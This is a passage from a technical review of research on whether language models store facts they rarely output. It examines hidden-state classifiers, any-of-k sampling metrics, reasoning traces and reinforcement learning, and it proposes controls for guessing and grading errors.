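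"Volvo" did come up in the samples, so the B58 question passes the any-of-1,000 test. A more striking result is that for 9% of questions, no sample contained the gold answer, yet the classifier scored it above every wrong candidate once the researchers added it to the candidates. They also report that 7.2% of questions meet three conditions: no sample was correct, the model gives the gold answer a probability below 1%, and the classifier ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. The probability condition should exclude almost nothing, since an answer with a probability of 1% would be absent from 1,000 samples only 0.004% of the time. The drop from 9% presumably reflects some other difference in the counting.

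Chance alone is a poor explanation for these cases. The spouse questions averaged more than 200 distinct wrong answers each, and a random ordering of 200 wrong answers and one correct one would put the correct one first about 0.5% of the time. The classifier ranks the correct answer first for roughly a sixth of the questions without a correct sample. The strength of the evidence varies greatly between individual cases, because with only four wrong answers, the correct one would come first by chance one time in five.

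Drawing more samples would not have helped much. On questions about authors, the last 200 of Mistral's 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the total probability of the distinct answers found. If the model gives the gold answer's exact wording a probability of one in a million, it would take about 690,000 samples to have an even chance of seeing it at least once.

When the researchers added the missing gold answers, the accuracy of choosing by classifier score rose from 23.7% to 32.0%. The gain was 12 points for Mistral, 9 for Llama and only 4 for Gemma, so models seem to differ considerably in how often they recognize an answer that they never write.

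### How far to trust the classifier

To keep the classifier from learning the test facts during its own training, Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training set. For questions about spouses, they also made sure that no one asked about in one set was an answer in the other. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 2,000 questions made little difference, which suggests that the classifier had enough examples.

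*LUMOS* also suggests that such classifiers depend on what the model has learned. The OLMo 2 models' training data is public, so the researchers could compare multiple-choice questions about facts in that data with questions about later events. Classifiers trained on hidden states scored 71% to 83% on facts in the data and 51% to 64% on later events. We would not expect such a gap if the classifiers could supply the facts themselves. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the researchers kept only the questions about later events that the models had consistently failed in open-ended form.

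A classifier could also succeed by relying on what correct answers look like. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had models write the conclusions of logical arguments and tried to predict which conclusions were correct. For a model with four billion parameters, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, separated correct from incorrect conclusions better than a hidden-state classifier did, scoring 0.947 against 0.818 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. In *Inside-Out*, a wrong answer to a question about someone's spouse is usually still a well-formed name, so these cues should be much weaker.

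They may still matter for the gold answers that the researchers added by hand. In training, every correct example was a greedy answer that matched the database entry exactly, while every wrong example was sampled at T = 2, where garbled or odd wording is more likely. The classifier could therefore have learned to favour tidy names. In the test, the added answer was also a tidy database entry, and it competed with answers the model had sampled at T = 1. A simple check would be to also add the gold answer from a different question and see how often the classifier ranks that equally tidy but wrong answer first. If this rarely happened, the 9% would be much more convincing.

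Villuri and colleagues raise a separate doubt about whether internal states are needed. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Its output was "yes" every time, although half the conclusions were false. A hidden-state classifier separated true conclusions from false ones with a score of 0.964, but the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" did nearly as well, at 0.887. The information had reached the output, but a strong bias towards "yes" hid it. In a model with eight billion parameters, the classifier's advantage shrank to 0.008.

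That explanation does not fit *Inside-Out* very well. The paper compares only the order of the candidates, and a bias towards "correct" that raises P(True) for every candidate leaves that order unchanged. P(True) was the best of the three output scores in every setting, but the classifier still ranked more pairs correctly, by a relative margin of 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. It is still unknown whether asking the model a better question would close the gap, because the experiment tried only three output scores and one wording for P(True).

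In many experiments, the classifier could do well by detecting easy questions. Ashuach and colleagues predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, and found that another model's hidden states usually worked about as well as its own. On factual questions where the two models disagreed, the model's own states had an advantage of about 5%. These results are a good reason to doubt classifiers that predict success across different questions. In *Inside-Out*, however, the classifier ranks candidate answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot help it.

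Ranking the gold answer above every wrong candidate is a fragile test because one grading mistake can change the result. Rejecting a correct sample would make a question seem to have no hits, while accepting a wrong one would remove the question from the 9%. These errors can push the figure either way, though the audit found no false rejections. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge the problem and use the share of correctly ordered pairs as their main measure, since a single mistake changes it much less.

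Because of the cost, they also asked each question in only one wording, although their definition calls for an average over all wordings. This may matter less than it seems, since Calderon and colleagues compared two phrasings of the WikiProfile questions and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. Those tests compared overall performance, so a new wording could still change which facts a model recalls.

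Adding context to a prompt may matter more than rewording the question. If Calderon and colleagues are right that a different prompt could bring out such facts, the 9% are hard to elicit with one particular question but not inaccessible. Placing a related passage before each of those questions and sampling again would test this, as long as the passage did not make the answer easy to guess. If the answers then appeared, "hidden" would be too strong a word, though the any-of-1,000 test with the original prompt would still have missed them.

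Some evidence of recognition also comes from a test without a trained classifier. Sok and colleagues gave models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model, but the token is also a hint. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris. To control for this, they paired questions with the same type of answer and tried each question with both its own first token and its partner's. They chose pairs in which the model had found the two tokens about equally likely, and used only questions for which the correct token was not among the model's leading candidates. Four models continued more confidently from the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The effect is modest, but it is hard to explain by a learned preference for tidy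 names or by the hint in the token.

### What any-of-k gets wrong

Together, the two main results show roughly how often any-of-1,000 and the classifier agree. The figures are averages over the three models, rounded to whole percentages.

| | Classifier ranks a correct answer first | Classifier ranks a wrong answer first |
|---|---|---|
| At least one correct sample | 24% | 21% |
| No correct sample | 9% | 47% |

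The any-of-1,000 test and the classifier disagree on about 30% of the questions. If the classifier were always right, the model would not recognize nearly half of the facts that pass the test, and it would recognize about a sixth of those that fail. These are only estimates, because the classifier makes mistakes. The evidence for false passes is stronger than the evidence for false failures, because the most frequent answer and the most probable answer are also wrong on about half of the questions with a correct sample. The evidence for false failures depends much more on the classifier and on the answers added by hand.

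Changing k cannot fix both problems, because any change that reduces one makes the other worse. Asking the model to judge each candidate answer, including the gold answer, would add information that sampling alone cannot provide.

The choice of criterion changes which model seems to know the most. Gemma comes first under any-of-1,000, with 49.8% against 44.2% for Llama and 38.9% for Mistral. When the classifier chooses from a list that always includes the gold answer, Gemma comes last, with 27.6% against 34.5% for Llama and 33.9% for Mistral. Gemma's different prompt and differences between the three classifiers may explain part of this reversal.

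## When no sample is correct: what reasoning and further training recover

A model that misses a question n times in a row probably has a low hit rate for it, but the hit rate need not be zero. A fact with hit rate p produces n misses with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest hit rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Samples, all wrong | Upper limit on p | Chance of this if p = 1% | Chance of this if p = 0.1% |
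|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 92% | 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% | 90% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 28% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% | 37% |

Most facts with no hits will have hit rates well below the limit. If hit rates follow the Beta(0.1, 1) distribution from the earlier example, facts with 128 misses have an average hit rate of 0.08%, and about 7% of them would produce a hit in another 128 samples.

The limit applies only to the prompt, settings and model that produced the samples. Letting the model reason first, or training it further, can change p, so a later correct answer doesn't contradict the earlier misses, though it leaves open where the answer came from. The classifier in *Inside-Out* ranked first some correct answers that the models had never written, which suggests that models store some of the facts that sampling misses. Two experiments from 2026 tested ways to get models to output such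 answers.

### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models can write a passage of reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested three models whose reasoning can be switched off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. For each question, they drew 100 samples with reasoning on and 100 with it off, and graded only the final answers. They computed pass@k for k up to 100 on SimpleQA-Verified and on 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions.

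Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets. The gain often grew with k, and pass@k sometimes nearly doubled, as it did for Qwen on SimpleQA-Verified. In mathematics, by contrast, Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning led at small k and fell behind at large k.

To summarise a whole curve in one number, Gekhman and colleagues define Ω as a weighted average of the relative improvement at each k:

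Ω(N) = Σ_{k=1}^{N} k · [(pass@k with reasoning − pass@k without) / pass@k without] / Σ_{k=1}^{N} k.

Gekhman and colleagues use N = 100. Each k is weighted by its own value, so values above 70 receive just over half of the total weight, and the first ten together receive 1%. Ω therefore mostly measures how reasoning affects the most lenient tests. It is also relative, so a rise from 10% to 20% counts five times as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. They found a higher Ω for weaker models and for the harder question set, and suggest that weaker models have more hidden knowledge for reasoning to bring out. Some of that pattern arises because weaker models and harder questions have lower baseline scores, so the same gain is divided by a smaller number.

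The sampling settings may have contributed to Qwen's result. Following the developer's recommendations, the researchers set top-p to 0.8 without reasoning and 0.95 with it. The stricter setting removes more unlikely answers, so it could lower the curve without reasoning at large k. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same settings in both modes (T = 1 and top-p at 0.95), but truncation may affect the modes differently even when the settings match. If truncation always removes an answer when the model responds directly, a reasoning trace may change the context enough to move that answer above the cut-off. Repeating the comparison without truncation would show how many of the "unreachable" answers the sampler had removed.

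There is little evidence that reasoning helps simply because some questions need several steps. SimpleQA-Verified labels 903 of its 1,000 questions as single-step, and Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning. But there are few such questions, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

Other researchers have found the same benefit with one attempt per question. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) forced three open models to leave their reasoning traces empty. Accuracy on two sets of closed-book questions fell by an average of 6.9 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 60.1% to 45.2% on trivia.

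### What the trace contributes

A reasoning trace gives the model more computation as well as more text to read. To separate the two, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. Single-sample accuracy rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 with this filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less at both small and large k, so the gain does not come only from being in reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew with filler length up to about 2,000 tokens and declined from about 4,000.

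With real traces, average accuracy was 27.9% and 56.9% on slightly smaller selections of the same questions. Meaningless text therefore seems to provide most of the benefit of reasoning at k = 1. Real traces were still clearly better over the whole range of k, so their content probably matters most with many samples.

In one example, the model was asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without reasoning, and 2018, the correct year, with either a real reasoning trace or the long filler. This is a poor illustration of recall, because someone who knew only that the induction was recent could easily guess either year.

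To test whether the content of the reasoning traces mattered, Gekhman and colleagues had another model extract the factual statements from each trace. They deleted statements that repeated the question or identified the gold answer or the model's own answer as the solution. They then gave the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k and did much better than filler of the same length. They call the effect factual priming, meaning that recalling related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve.

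The filter left in statements that mentioned the correct answer in another context, so the model could sometimes have picked it from the list. The researchers therefore also tested deleting every statement that contained the answer. The benefit shrank but remained well above that of filler.

Such a list can help by ruling out wrong answers as well as by priming the right one. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model first named a king from a different dynasty, and with filler it named the seventh king. Given a list of the first nine kings, it correctly answered Birendra. The list may have primed the next name in a familiar sequence, but it also ruled out nine candidates, including the seventh king.

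The model generates these facts itself, so some are false. Gekhman and colleagues checked every extracted fact with a model that could search the web, and compared traces whose facts were all correct with traces containing at least one error:

| Correct final answers | All facts correct | At least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

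Hard questions could cause both kinds of error, so they also compared the two groups of traces within each question. Plotting one group's success rate against the other's gave slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. They interpret this as a harmful effect of false facts, since the slope should be 1 if false facts had no effect. But random error in the rate on the horizontal axis also flattens the slope. If true success rates averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each estimate came from ten traces (the minimum they allowed), the slope would be about 0.85 even if false facts had no effect. Most questions presumably had more traces than that, so random error may not explain the whole result.

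A simulation of choosing among traces avoids the problem. Averaged over the same questions, traces that stated any facts led to a correct answer 30.2% of the time on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 31.3% for traces whose facts were all correct. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 58.4% and 59.8%. The effect within a question is therefore in the same direction as in the table, but it seems to be much smaller.

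### Several tries in one sample?

Gekhman and colleagues report that the reasoning traces often list candidate answers, so a single sample may include many attempts at the question, although the grader scores only the last.

Suppose a trace lists m candidates, each drawn independently with the hit rate p of a direct answer. If the correct answer is on the list, the model chooses it with probability s. The hit rate with reasoning is then

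s · [1 − (1 − p)^m].

Listing candidates helps only if the model can choose among them better than chance. If p = 0.5% and m = 10, the correct answer is on 4.9% of the lists. If the model always identified it, pass@100 would rise from 39% to 99%. If the model picked from the list at random, s would be one in ten, and pass@100 would stay at 39%.

If the model always recognises the correct answer among its candidates, 100 reasoning traces that each list ten candidates have the same coverage as 1,000 direct answers. Comparing the two modes at the same k therefore favours reasoning if the aim is to find which answers the model can produce at all. Gekhman and colleagues stopped at 100 samples in both modes. If direct answers caught up by k = 1,000, reasoning would have made the search more efficient without reaching any new correct answers. Filler text cannot list candidates, so candidate listing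 explains at most part of reasoning's advantage.

A trace in Ma and Hewitt's paper shows how hard it is to tell guessing from recall. The model is asked which country's largest hydroelectric plant is the Manuel M. Torres Dam. It considers Mexico, Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before correctly settling on Mexico. The list of four countries looks like guesswork, and the dam's Spanish name narrows the choice. But the trace also gives the dam's fuller name, Manuel Moreno Torres, and places it on the Grijalva River in Chiapas, details that are much harder to guess than the country.

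Calderon and colleagues come closest to controlling for guessing. They divided the WikiProfile facts that a model did not know without reasoning into those it had encoded (could produce when given the preceding Wikipedia text) and those it had not. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts but at most about 20% of the others. A recovered fact had to pass a majority test on all four questions, so an occasional lucky answer would not have been enough.

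They also argue that more varied answers are not the main cause of the gains, because reasoning made the models correct more consistently on the same question, which fits recall better than a wider spread of guesses. The comparison is still not a clean test, since the encoded facts probably had higher hit rates to begin with and needed a smaller improvement to pass. Facts that are easy to infer from a passage may also be easier to infer from a reasoning trace. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning added 20 points on facts from rarely read pages and 11 on facts from popular ones.

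*Thinking to Recall* includes no guessing baseline. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the gain on its four EntityQuestions relations, except possibly the one about manufacturers. Luck is harder to rule out on SimpleQA-Verified, where many answers are dates or numbers.

### Training a model to recall

*Beyond Reasoning* tests whether reinforcement learning can improve answers given without a reasoning trace. Yang and colleagues had a model draw five answers to each training question at temperature 1, and a grader marked each answer right or wrong. Training then made the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all five answers received the same mark, they had no effect on training. The model went through the questions eight times, so it made 40 attempts at each.

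Test questions that asked for the same fact as a training question were removed, which reduced the test set of Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, from 3,610 questions to 3,300. The table gives greedy-decoding accuracy, in percent, before training, after ordinary fine-tuning on the gold answers, and after reinforcement learning.

| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
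|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2 / 29.5 / 46.4 | 22.8 / 25.4 / 36.9 | 21.4 / 23.7 / 34.1 |
| TriviaQA | 63.5 / 62.4 / 69.9 | 54.9 / 57.7 / 65.9 | 49.4 / 51.8 / 59.9 |
| PopQA | 23.5 / 29.5 / 31.4 | 21.1 / 25.7 / 27.5 | 17.0 / 22.1 / 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 / 5.4 / 4.7 | 3.6 / 3.9 / 4.3 | 4.2 / 4.0 / 3.9 |

A 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 also gained 15 points on Natural Questions. Before this training, taking the most frequent of 32 answers barely improved the models' accuracy, so the training did more than make them produce the answer they already gave most often.

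Yang and colleagues then took the Natural Questions items that each model had failed under greedy decoding and grouped them by how many of 128 samples from the untrained model were correct. The trained models correctly answered about 52% of the questions with 9 to 16 correct samples and about 84% of those with 65 or more. They still correctly answered 6–13% of the questions with no correct samples, depending on the model.

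One more sample from the model before this training would have been right at most about 2.3% of the time on these zero-hit questions, and probably far less on average, so the training changed something. It also had more effect than the fine-tuning in the SliCK experiments, after which no model correctly answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown facts, although the models and questions were different.

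The trained models needed only one or two samples to match the coverage that the untrained ones reached with 16 or 32, but by k = 256 the gap had narrowed considerably. Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning moves stored facts from the unlikely end of the distribution to the top and adds no new ones. The gap widened in *Thinking to Recall*, but that experiment ended at k = 100, and its curves might also converge later.

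### Were the facts there all along?

The narrowing curves are good evidence that the untrained models could produce most of the answers, but weaker evidence that the models knew them, because coverage from guessing also rises with k and eventually levels off. If training had only turned scattered guesses into better first guesses, we would expect equal coverage at k = 256.

The zero-hit repairs have several possible explanations besides stored knowledge. Suppose the untrained model answers "the 1990s" to every question about a certain kind of date, and the gold answers are years. The grader rejects all 128 samples. If training then teaches the model to name a year, picking one at random from the right decade would repair 10% of such questions, with no better access to the fact.

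The grader could also have wrongly rejected the same correct wording 128 times. In the audit described earlier, the grader rejected correct answers more often before training than after. So some answers that training seemed to fix may already have been correct.

A third possibility is that the model was trained on related questions. Under the instructions for removing duplicates, "Who wrote the Harry Potter series?" and "Which author created the character Hermione Granger?" count as different facts. A model trained on one could well do better on the other.

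PopQA gives the clearest sign that something other than recall contributes to the gain from reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning on other facts achieved 73% to 96% of that gain, although it could not have taught the model the test answers. PopQA comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models*, and some of its relations, such as colour, have few possible answers. Learning which answers are common would help on these. On Natural Questions, fine-tuning achieved at most 18% of the gain, so learning common answers is unlikely to explain the improvement there.

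Yang and colleagues also trained models on selected questions. Training only on questions with no correct answers in 128 samples, about 18% of the training data, produced 83% of the full gain. The researchers take this to mean that hard-to-reach facts drive the improvement. But a set of the same size with 3 to 64 correct answers per question produced 70%, and one with at least 65 produced 31%. These shares add up to 184%, so the three sets must have taught the models much of the same thing, which looks more like a general habit than the recovery of particular facts.

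During training on the zero-hit questions, the share of correct answers rose steadily, which Yang and colleagues see as further evidence that the facts had been stored. But rewarding a lucky guess reinforces it, so training can also teach the model a fact it never knew. For example, a model that picked at random among 195 countries would get all 128 initial samples wrong about half the time. It would then have a 19% chance of picking the right country at least once in its 40 training attempts and being rewarded for it.

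A general habit learned in training can carry over to cases that training never rewarded. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained models in a small artificial world of text puzzles, where a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. In one run, the model never tried the alternative on a particular obstacle during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned to switch tools after repeated failures and applied this everywhere. A model can therefore improve on held-out facts without any new information about them. But the puzzle offered only two tools, so the habit was enough to give the right action. For a factual question, a comparable habit could be better retrieval or better guessing.

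SimpleQA should help tell these apart, because its questions are hard and a typical answer is seldom correct. None of the three models improved much on it. Yang and colleagues suggest that correct answers were too rare during training to provide a useful signal. That cannot be the whole explanation, since training on the other datasets, where correct answers were common, did not help on SimpleQA either. The results fit two further explanations. The models may not have stored these facts, which is plausible at seven or eight billion parameters, or the training may have improved a kind of answering that works on ordinary trivia but fails on questions chosen to be difficult.

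### Later results

No like-for-like replication of *Beyond Reasoning* seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest work is *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used the *Beyond Reasoning* method as a baseline for its own. Training Qwen2.5-7B with the baseline method changed accuracy from 28.7% to 28.5% on Natural Questions, from 51.6% to 52.0% on TriviaQA and from 18.0% to 18.3% on PopQA.

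These results are much less favourable than those of Yang and colleagues, who found clear gains even when the training and test questions came from different datasets. But Ying and colleagues trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, included retrieved facts related to the question in their prompts, and used a different grader. Any of these differences could explain the failure to improve, so it limits how far Yang and colleagues' result generalises but doesn't refute that result.

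Part of what looks like better recall can be better formatting. Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA by reinforcement learning with reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 36.5% to 63.6% by exact match, but only from 60.1% to 70.0% under more lenient grading, in which another model first extracted the answer and extra words were allowed. About 17 of the 27 points therefore disappeared. On SimpleQA, the gain under the more lenient grading was 0.6 points and not statistically significant. Ma and Hewitt could not identify a consistent improvement in the reasoning traces, and remark that the trained model sometimes seems to "just guess more accurately".

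*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found a similar mixture in mathematics. Short training mostly improved the format of the answers, while longer training also produced a modest gain in reasoning. The researchers then took 29 grade-school problems that a small model failed under greedy decoding but solved after training, and sampled the original model 64 times on each. It solved all 29 at least once, and its samples were correct 23.5% of the time on average, so the answers were not hard to reach even before training.

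*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) reports on physics problems that can lead a model to apply a formula outside the range where it holds. Reinforcement learning rarely repaired the types of problem that the original model never solved in 64 samples. Qwen3-8B learned 6 of the 32 types for which fewer than 0.5% of its samples had been correct, and all 10 of the types for which more than 10% had been. A 6–13% repair rate after zero correct samples is broadly consistent with this. However, a model can work out the answer to a physics problem it has never seen, which it cannot do for the name of someone's spouse.

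### The missing control

Yang and colleagues, like Gekhman and colleagues, ran no guessing baseline. Earlier research on prompts shows why keeping the test facts out of training is not enough to rule out correct guesses. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) examined methods that search for the prompt that draws the most facts out of a model. These methods used one set of facts to find the prompt and another to test it, but all of them could still exploit regularities in the training facts about which answers were likely. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, notes that optimised prompts can get correct answers even from models with random parameters, which have stored no facts.

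Reinforcement learning needs a similar control, such as testing the trained model on events that happened after its original training data ended. The model cannot have stored those facts, so any improvement on them must come from guessing, formatting or grading. If accuracy rose by 10 points on these events and by 15 on older facts, better recall would explain only about 5 points of the gain on older facts.

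The control suggested earlier, grading the answers to one question against the gold answer to another, would work for both experiments. If reasoning or training makes accidental matches more common, part of the gain comes from guessing typical answers better. If accidental matches stay rare while accuracy rises, recall is the better explanation.

Reporting repairs separately by type of answer would be most useful for the zero-hit questions. Guessing could plausibly repair 10% of questions about years or countries, but almost none about spouses. A repair rate near 10% for spouses, after a check for related training questions and grading errors, would be strong evidence that the model had stored those marriages even though none of its 128 samples named the right person.
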